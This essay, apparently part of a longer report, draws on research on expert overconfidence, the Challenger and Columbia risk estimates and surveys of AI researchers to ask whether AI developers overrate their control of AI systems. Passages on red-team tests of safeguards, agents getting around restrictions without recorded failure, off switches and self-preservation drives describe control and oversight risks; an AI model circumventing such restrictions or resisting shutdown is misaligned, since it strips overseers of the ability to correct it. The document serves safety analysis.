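Part of the problem may be that people think they understand more than they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, so the lower ratings were not simply modesty after a difficult task.

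The basic effect has held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran preregistered replications of a later experiment in which people had to explain political policies. Participants again felt they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them. That experiment had also reported that people's views became more moderate, but the replications did not find this, so discovering a gap in their knowledge did not necessarily change what people wanted to do.

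In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil tested people with more training. Better-educated people judged fairly accurately how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but they overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. Fisher and Keil suggest that graduates remember having understood a subject and don't notice how much detail they have since forgotten. Few independent studies have tested this result. It may also apply less to practising engineers, who have had less time to forget.

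An AI company could use the same method as a quick check. Before an engineer says how sure she is that the off switch works, she could write out each step between pressing it and the agent stopping. Any step she can't fill in is a good place to start testing.

Some people even claim to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning showed people a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after allowing for their actual knowledge. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that did not exist.

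The same three researchers later pooled 17 of their own studies and found that people with more real knowledge claimed somewhat less false knowledge. So the false claims came from feeling like an expert rather than from being one. These results come from a single team, but they fit the other evidence that experts are somewhat better than novices at knowing what they know.

The evidence that feeling expert makes people closed-minded is weaker. Ottati and colleagues (2015) proposed that society allows experts to be more dogmatic, and that people who feel like experts therefore become so. In some of their experiments, participants who had done well on an easy political quiz reported being less open to other political opinions than participants who had struggled with a hard one. Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated several of the experiments and found the effect with only some of the methods for making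 people feel expert. Even where the effect appears, it comes from briefly changing how people see themselves, which may have little in common with years of specialised work.

### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to expert overconfidence. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American forecasters' stated probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. When they said 70%, for example, it rained about 70% of the time. The forecasters also gave ranges for temperature, which is closer to what the embankment engineers did, and these ranges contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters said they would.

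A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction nearly every day and learns the next day whether it rained. *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, which cites the weather study, concludes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce all three forms of overconfidence. It also cites Gideon Keren's research on bridge, where players learn within minutes whether they made the number of tricks they promised. Keren found that expert players were very well calibrated and amateurs were overconfident.

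Neither example proves that feedback caused the good calibration. Forecasters can consult computer models and long weather records, which would help even someone who never learned from a mistake. Bridge players have no such help, but good calibration is useful in bridge, so it may be partly why some players became experts.

The currency experts are harder to explain. Forecasting exchange rates was part of their normal work, and they could see within a day whether a one-day forecast was right, yet their 90% ranges contained the answer about half the time. Possibly they normally learned whether the rate had moved in the direction they expected, but rarely counted how many of their ranges had contained the actual rate. Scoring a forecaster's stated probabilities gives feedback on calibration, which watching the results alone may not.

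McKenzie and colleagues describe another obstacle, which they credit to Yaniv and Foster. People can see at once that a range is narrow and therefore useful, but they may not find out for years that it was wrong. It also takes many ranges to show that someone is badly calibrated. An expert who keeps giving narrow ranges may therefore be praised for them long before she learns of any mistakes.

Geotechnical engineers get far less feedback than forecasters do. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure. An engineer who worked on ten new dams had a 97% chance of never seeing one fail this way. If she believed the risk was one in 10,000, her experience would almost certainly have given her no reason to change her mind.

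When engineers compare their calculations with measurements, they have usually seen the measurements first. *General Report of Technical Session 3B* (Van and Barends) reviews papers on how well calculations matched measured ground movements, and nearly all the calculations were made after the measurements. The engineers were satisfied when their results came within 10 to 50% of the measured values, although they already knew those values. Explaining a result in hindsight can improve a model, but it doesn't show whether the engineer would have predicted the result or how sure she would have been.

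Even a clear measurement can be hard to interpret while a structure is still standing. Baecher and Bonaparte's lecture booklet describes a landfill in Maine that collapsed in 1989. Several months earlier, engineers had calculated that the forces holding the slope up were about equal to those pulling it down. Instruments showed the ground moving 1.5 millimetres a month, which the engineers judged "high, but acceptable". Then a six-foot excavation at the foot of the slope triggered a slide of 650,000 cubic yards of waste in about a minute. Investigators found that the engineers had been pessimistic about the strength of the soil and optimistic about the weight of the waste, underestimating both by 25 to 30%.

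### The feedback AI researchers get

AI researchers face some questions that resemble tomorrow's rain and others that give them less to learn from than a new dam would.

| Prediction | Chances to learn | Time until the answer | Clarity of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Almost every day | One day | Very clear |
| Will this new dam survive its first filling? | A few in a career | Months or years | Clear if it fails, less so if it holds |
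| Will this agent complete a test without breaking a rule? | Many each day | Minutes or hours | Fairly clear if the logs record what it did |
| Could developers stop a system far more capable than any today? | None yet | Unknown | Perhaps unclear until they have to try |

AI researchers could become as well calibrated as weather forecasters at predicting a system's short-term behaviour, because they can run the same test hundreds of times and get results the same afternoon. But they would need to write down a probability before each test and score it afterwards. A researcher who explains results only after seeing them is like the engineers who did their calculations after the measurements.

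Good calibration on these tests might not carry over to systems that nobody has built. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain well has had no practice predicting the climate in 50 years, and a researcher's daily successes with current models are a similarly limited guide to future ones. Those successes could still make her feel more qualified to judge future models. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* warns that some kinds of experience raise confidence without improving accuracy.

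The engineers in the embankment exercise committed in advance to predictions about failure itself, and AI developers could get more useful feedback by doing the same with safeguards. Before a red team (a group that tries to break a system's protections) starts work, each engineer could estimate how many of its next 100 attempts will succeed and give a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the actual number. Repeating this for 20 different safeguards would test each engineer's judgment much better than a single embankment could. If the results were independent, a calibrated engineer would have only about a 2% chance of giving five or fewer ranges that contained the actual number. The developers should also record whether the missed estimates were too high or too low, since an engineer who repeatedly expects fewer successful attacks than occur is overestimating the safeguards.

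## NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Shuttles had flown 24 earlier missions without losing a crew, so NASA had to judge the risk of a rare disaster from a short run of successes.

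NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report. At management's rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

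The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss in every 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been 39% if the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

### Engineers, managers and other estimates

Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk from the Shuttle's main engines, and the manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than NASA's. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman gathered some of these views in informal interviews and doesn't report how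 many engineers he asked.

Management's figure is also uncertain. Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that NASA's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the management figure Feynman reports, but still far too low.

Other analysts estimated the risk before and after the accident. In the table, the 1 in 78 figure comes from the same newspaper article, and the other figures come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

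| When | Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A contractor's engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Another contractor's analysis, using more data | About 1 in 35 |
| Just after Challenger | A contractor's study for NASA | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's analysis of part of the system | 1 in 131 |
| 2003–2010 | Full analyses after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
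| In hindsight | Reconstructed risk of the very first flight | 1 in 12 |

An estimate of about 1 in 35 existed three years before Challenger. If the reconstruction in the last row is right, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 were much too optimistic about the early flights. The people who made the reconstruction knew about both accidents, which helped them see what had been dangerous but may also have led them to overestimate those dangers.

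The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. He noted that the Shuttle's risk from its boosters would be twice the figure for one rocket, because it had two. NASA officials set these pessimistic figures aside on the grounds that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

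### What 24 safe flights could show

If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.99²⁴, or 79%. With management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been 99.98%. The 24 safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times more likely under management's figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have given management's figure a probability of 56% after the 24th. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure, so it outweighed the evidence from all the earlier flights combined.

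The record was stronger evidence against very high risks. If the reconstructed risk of 1 in 12 had applied to each of the 24 flights, the chance of all of them ending safely would have been only 12%. In that case, NASA was moderately lucky, and its luck made the Shuttle look safer than it was.

There is a general rule for records with no failures. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with n safe trials, statisticians look for the probability of failure, p, at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

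(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 24 flights the rule gives 12.5%, or 1 in 8 (the exact answer is 11.7%). The bound would fall to 1 in 100 after about 300 safe flights, and to 1 in 100,000 after about 300,000.

This bound isn't a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a record of no failures with other knowledge, and warns that using the bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a manager who compared safeguards by their upper bounds would prefer an old one that fails 10% of the time to a new one that passed all 20 of its tests, because the new one's bound is 15%.

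Suppose that someone in 1986 had treated the history of other rockets as equivalent to 50 Shuttle flights with two losses. Adding the Shuttle's 24 safe flights would give two losses in 74, or 1 in 37. A manager who started out as confident as if he had seen 100,000 flights with one loss would have moved to 1 in 100,024. Both estimates depend mostly on what the person believed before the Shuttle flew, so the dispute was about whether those beliefs had a good basis.

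The rule of three also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about low temperatures, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that launching was unsafe. Changes that seem unrelated to safety can also affect the risk. Years later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and NASA's analysts estimated in retrospect that the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

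*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk of losing a Shuttle fell in steps, mostly after accidents had revealed what needed fixing. The risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. Each safe landing gave people at NASA a reason to feel more confident, even though the causes of the danger remained.

### When a crack stopped counting as a failure

No crew had died on a Shuttle flight before Challenger, but there had been difficulties and near accidents. Feynman argued that if the risk had really been 1 in 100,000, almost every flight should have been trouble-free, so these problems were evidence of a much higher risk.

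How good a safety record looks also depends on what people count as a failure. NASA seems to have begun with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for certifying engines, which required two samples to run without failing for twice the time being approved. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest known cracks in the Shuttle's engines appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for every blade, which removed the twofold margin. Some people then argued that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed.

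Officials used similar reasoning to conclude that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". Hot gas had eaten a third of the way into one ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack one-third of the way through a beam. The bridge was designed not to crack at all, so it had no safety factor, even though it was still standing.

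The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, which means accepting a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it so far. In *System Effects*, Vaughan says the engineers received mixed evidence about the O-rings. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which convinced them that they had found the cause and fixed it. Some damage went beyond what they had agreed to accept, but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect to see it again. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed part of how the Shuttle worked.

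Vaughan also explains why NASA's reviews didn't stop this. Senior officials relied on the project groups for engineering analysis, so each level of review built on the conclusion of the one below. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and could not run their own tests. NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time to study ambiguous ones thoroughly.

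Feynman and Vaughan disagree about how the engineers saw the danger. Feynman compared relying on earlier safe flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes a shared culture among the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the booster problem. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer might think that the whole Shuttle had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster but still regard O-ring erosion as an acceptable part of that risk.

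NASA changed its procedures because of Challenger, but the pattern recurred with Columbia. Pieces of insulating foam had struck the Shuttle on earlier flights without causing a disaster, until one broke the edge of Columbia's wing. Days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Benjamin and colleagues judge that people underestimated both dangers largely because earlier successes had made them overconfident, but also because the models NASA used to predict damage were poorly tested.

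Two accidents don't show how often accepting a warning sign leads to harm. Vaughan notes that many parts of the Shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Most of these anomalies never destroyed anything, and some of the people who accepted them were presumably right to do so. To know whether NASA's engineers accepted too many anomalies, one would need to track all the ones they accepted, including the harmless ones that nobody investigated afterwards.

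### Projects that should have stopped

Critch's list of biases also included escalation of commitment, or throwing good money after bad. In 1992 California began a computer system for child support under a $75.5 million contract. It cancelled the project in 1997, after spending $100 million, and the final cost may have been as high as $345 million. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) opened *Why Software Projects Escalate* with this example because they wanted to know how common such cases are.

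Keil and colleagues surveyed American auditors of information systems and received 579 replies, a response rate of 26%. The auditors judged whether troubled projects had escalated, meaning that they continued when someone should have stopped or redirected them. Of the 361 most experienced auditors, 81% had seen this in at least one of their last five projects. The auditors' answers implied that 30 to 40% of projects escalated, depending on how the question was asked. The average escalating project ran on for 21 months.

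Only 23% of the escalated projects were completed and successful, compared with 84% of the others. Keil and colleagues had asked some auditors to choose a project that should have been stopped or redirected and others to choose one that had gone smoothly, which almost guaranteed large differences and makes the comparison less informative. Auditors who knew that a project had ended badly may also have overstated how clear the warnings were at the time.

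The survey tested four explanations for why managers continue. They might want to justify their earlier decisions, avoid accepting a loss on money already spent, or protect their own careers, or they might think the goal is close. Closeness to the goal separated the two groups best, correctly classifying more than 70% of both. This fits a familiar problem in software, where programmers may report a project as 90% complete for half of its life. But the auditors were reporting their impressions of the manager's attitude, which are weak evidence of the real cause.

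People can protect their careers without making an error of judgment. A manager who expects to lose his job for reporting bad news may hide it even though he knows the project is failing. His superiors then continue the project because they haven't heard the news. In other cases, they hear it and ignore it. Keil and colleagues count both as escalation, so a project can escalate even if nobody involved is biased.

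In motivated reasoning, what someone wants to be true changes what they believe. Neither the normalization of deviance nor escalation requires this. An engineer can come to accept O-ring erosion after years of safe flights without particularly wanting the next launch to go ahead, and a manager can continue a project without believing that it will succeed.

The three also require different checks. A newcomer who wasn't there while the standard was gradually relaxed is more likely to notice normalization of deviance. A manager who didn't start a project has less need to justify it, although she may still want to finish it if it looks nearly done. Bringing in either person would do little about motivated reasoning if their pay also depended on the launch.

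Feynman offered two explanations for management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to secure funds, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Motivated reasoning is a third possibility, in which managers came to believe the figure because their funding depended on it. We can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

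### Toxicologists and their employers

Surveys of toxicologists show that people's judgments of risk can differ according to who employs them. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) asked members of the American Society of Toxicology whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Later surveys in Canada and Britain repeated the question. The table gives the percentage who agreed. The American and Canadian figures are from *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues), and the British figures are from *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996).

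| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the least likely to agree in all three countries, but the gap was much smaller outside the United States. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and about two-thirds of the toxicologists who received the Canadian and British surveys didn't answer.

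Answers to another question make the pattern more suspicious. In an abridged account of the American survey, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on humans, but less confident than the others when told that a test had found cancer. In Canada, 68% of industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general, but only 42% trusted a finding of cancer. Among academics the drop was smaller, from 72% to 58%. One would expect these answers from people who trust a method until it gives an unwelcome result.

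There is also a sound scientific reason to treat the two cases differently. In the British survey, 86% of all toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products, so they may have known more about this problem. If so, their views reflected better knowledge rather than their employers' interests.

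Self-selection could produce the same figures. Someone who thinks most chemicals are harmless is presumably more willing to work for a company that makes them. In Britain, the groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. The women rated nearly all the risks higher than the men did. Slovic and colleagues conclude that separating the causes would take further research.

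None of the surveys compared the answers with the chemicals' actual effects on people, so the academics may have been too worried, the industry toxicologists too relaxed, or both. Following toxicologists as they moved between universities and companies would help to separate motive from selection. If their views changed only after they moved, selection couldn't be the whole explanation, although the change might have come from something they learned in the new job.

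### How far this carries over to AI companies

Like NASA, AI companies are under pressure to keep to a schedule, and most of their releases so far have not led to a catastrophe, just as most Shuttle flights did not. But they have one large advantage over NASA, because they can test an AI agent thousands of times for much less than the cost of a single Shuttle flight.

That advantage is smaller than it seems. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without breaking a rule, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its rate of violations at 0.3% per task. The agent could still break a rule up to about 3,000 times in a million tasks. A thousand near-copies of one test would be even weaker evidence, because they would all miss the same faults. A new model, or an old one with access to new tools, may also behave differently from the system that was tested. Rockets tend to fail more often when they are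 new. Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run.

Companies can also make their records look better by counting fewer events as failures. If an agent gets around a restriction but does no damage, a developer could record this as a failure of control or as a harmless oddity. If the developer kept choosing the latter, the company would have no recorded failures even though the restriction doesn't work. Developers could guard against this by writing down what counts as a failure before testing starts and having someone outside the team approve any later change.

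It is harder to say who in an AI company would be overconfident. In Feynman's account, managers gave the worst estimates, and the people nearest the hardware were less confident. If AI companies are similar, executives may overestimate their control while the researchers under them have a more realistic view. That would count against the idea that building a system makes people overrate their control of it. But Rocketdyne suggests that working close to the hardware doesn't always make engineers cautious, and Vaughan thinks the engineers closest to the O-rings had accepted the danger along with their managers. The roles may also overlap in AI companies, since a researcher can own shares and help decide when to release a model.

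A company could check for a similar gap by asking its researchers and executives separately for the probability of a specific failure within the next year. If the executives' figure was a thousandth of the researchers', as it was at NASA, someone should explain the difference before the company releases the system.

Feynman's remarks on how NASA built the Shuttle's main engine may be just as relevant. Engineers usually study the materials and test each component before assembling an engine, but NASA designed this one and put it together all at once, which made faults expensive to trace and difficult to fix. AI developers do something similar when they train a whole model and look for dangerous behaviour afterwards. They can't take out one part and test it separately, so they have less reason than most engineers to be sure that they have found the cause of a fault.

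Feynman had much more praise for the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it the way a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Such errors had turned up only about six times. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another.

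## What AI researchers say in surveys about control and risk

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers much as Slovic and his colleagues surveyed toxicologists. Field (2025) asked the most direct question about control in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed people working on AI. Of those who answered, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

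Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from that fellowship.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to standard arguments about the dangers of AI, and used a language model to pick out their main objections. Only 87 people continued the survey after the passage.

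The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with five of the statements before the reading, followed by each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
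| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. They made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and only seven seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for example). If so, an average of 9/7 means that at least five of the seven strongly disagreed about the off switch and nobody agreed. The industry averages similarly fit 14 people. With so few people, the gap between industry and academia on the off switch could easily be chance.

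Many respondents had more mixed views than the group averages suggest. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

Respondents who agreed that AIs can always be turned off weren't necessarily overestimating control. The question doesn't distinguish between a chatbot on a company's own servers, about which they may have been right, and a future system more capable than its operators, about which the claim is much bolder. It also covers only turning a system off, which is one part of control.

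### Whether unfamiliarity explains the confidence

Field suggests that many sceptics simply haven't come across the research. For example, only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. (The paper's abstract states that 21% had "heard of" the idea, which is a slip. According to the detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about it.)

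People who knew the safety literature were also less likely to agree that we can always turn AIs off. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

This difference depends on a few people's answers. Only about 20 respondents could have been familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed amounts to three people. The 20 probably included most or all of the seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed. If all seven were included, three of the other 13 agreed, which is 23%. In groups this small, a gap between 23% and 41% could well be due to chance.

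The correlations are weak too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The seven safety researchers could account for much of this correlation. If their familiarity was two points higher than everyone else's on the five-point scale, which is a guess, they alone would create a correlation of about −0.16.

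Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether concern about AI or familiarity with safety concepts came first. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who thinks the worry is silly. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most of them hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

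The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could also argue that they may have been afraid because they didn't understand how the systems work. The survey supports this explanation about as well as it supports Field's.

The reading test was better suited to finding a cause because the passages were assigned at random. Three passages warned about advanced technology. They were by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; the computer scientist Bill Joy; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects.

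If people were confident mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, some of the passages would probably have changed their views more than they did. But five minutes of reading teaches people little, and only about 22 people finished each passage. Some readers clearly understood what they read and rejected it. One complained that the writer extrapolated "naively from a graph", a disagreement about evidence that more reading might not settle.

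Motivated reasoning is another possibility. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. People may have believed in the off switch because they wanted the technology. But sound reasoning could produce the same pattern, since anyone who already believed in the off switch would have had less reason to delay AGI.

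### Whether AI researchers are optimists at all

Many AI researchers are concerned about catastrophe, which one might not expect if they overestimate their control. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

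The news site DailyAI reports that 68.3% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore expected a good outcome while seeing a substantial risk of disaster. The survey doesn't establish whether 5% is too high or too low. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI specialists did.

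Critics of the survey included the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven. One objection in the Scientific American article is that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues make a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and argue that the question presupposed that researchers had special knowledge of the future and left no room for other kinds of concern.

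O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of the answers to this question concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

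The same researchers could have produced both surveys' results, even though the two may seem to contradict each other. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might well name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already happening. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the London team says the value of the answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in showing how researchers currently perceived the risks. The 3% figure therefore reflects researchers' priorities and provides very little evidence about whether they think AI can be controlled.

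In the London survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits would outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten of the London respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

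More than three-quarters of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results may not represent researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who had left them. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

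The figure of 20 out of 25 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field because of how Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited. They found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and professional contacts. Someone who has written about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, is more likely than most to take it seriously, though the interviewers also looked for people who disagreed.

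In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress, a more cautious request than an immediate slowdown. Some signatories went further individually, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

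Some researchers at these companies have also estimated the risk of extinction. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

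In a study described by MIT Sloan, 272 experts estimated 24 categories of risk using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts thought five of the categories were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, even if society took practical precautions over the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). The categories included deliberate misuse, so the estimates reflect more than the experts' views about control. Neil Thompson, a co-author, said the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks of that size intolerable.

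*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports similar concern in the most recent survey. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, whereas four in ten opposed maximum speed in 2024. Researchers may have become more worried, but different samples and question wordings could explain the difference even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers can also favour a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with control, such as the effect on jobs.

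This evidence suggests that AI researchers are aware of the danger. But a researcher can be pessimistic about AI in general and still trust her own team's safeguards too much. An employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, could still approve an inadequate safeguard. None of these results measures how likely respondents think it is that their own employer will lose control of a particular system.

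### Distance from the technology

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied who trusted the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the evidence had doubts because they knew how messy the tests were. People who were committed to the missiles but relied on other people's results, such as managers and users, had the fewest doubts. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival technology had many doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern a certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips at the middle group.

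Another sociologist, Harry Collins, argued that scientific findings look more certain to people far from the laboratory, an effect he described with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". If this is true of AI, the researchers who test a system should be less sure of it than the executives who announce it. The Shuttle estimates fit this only partly. NASA's engineers were less confident than its managers, but the engineers at the company that made the main engine were more confident than NASA's engineers.

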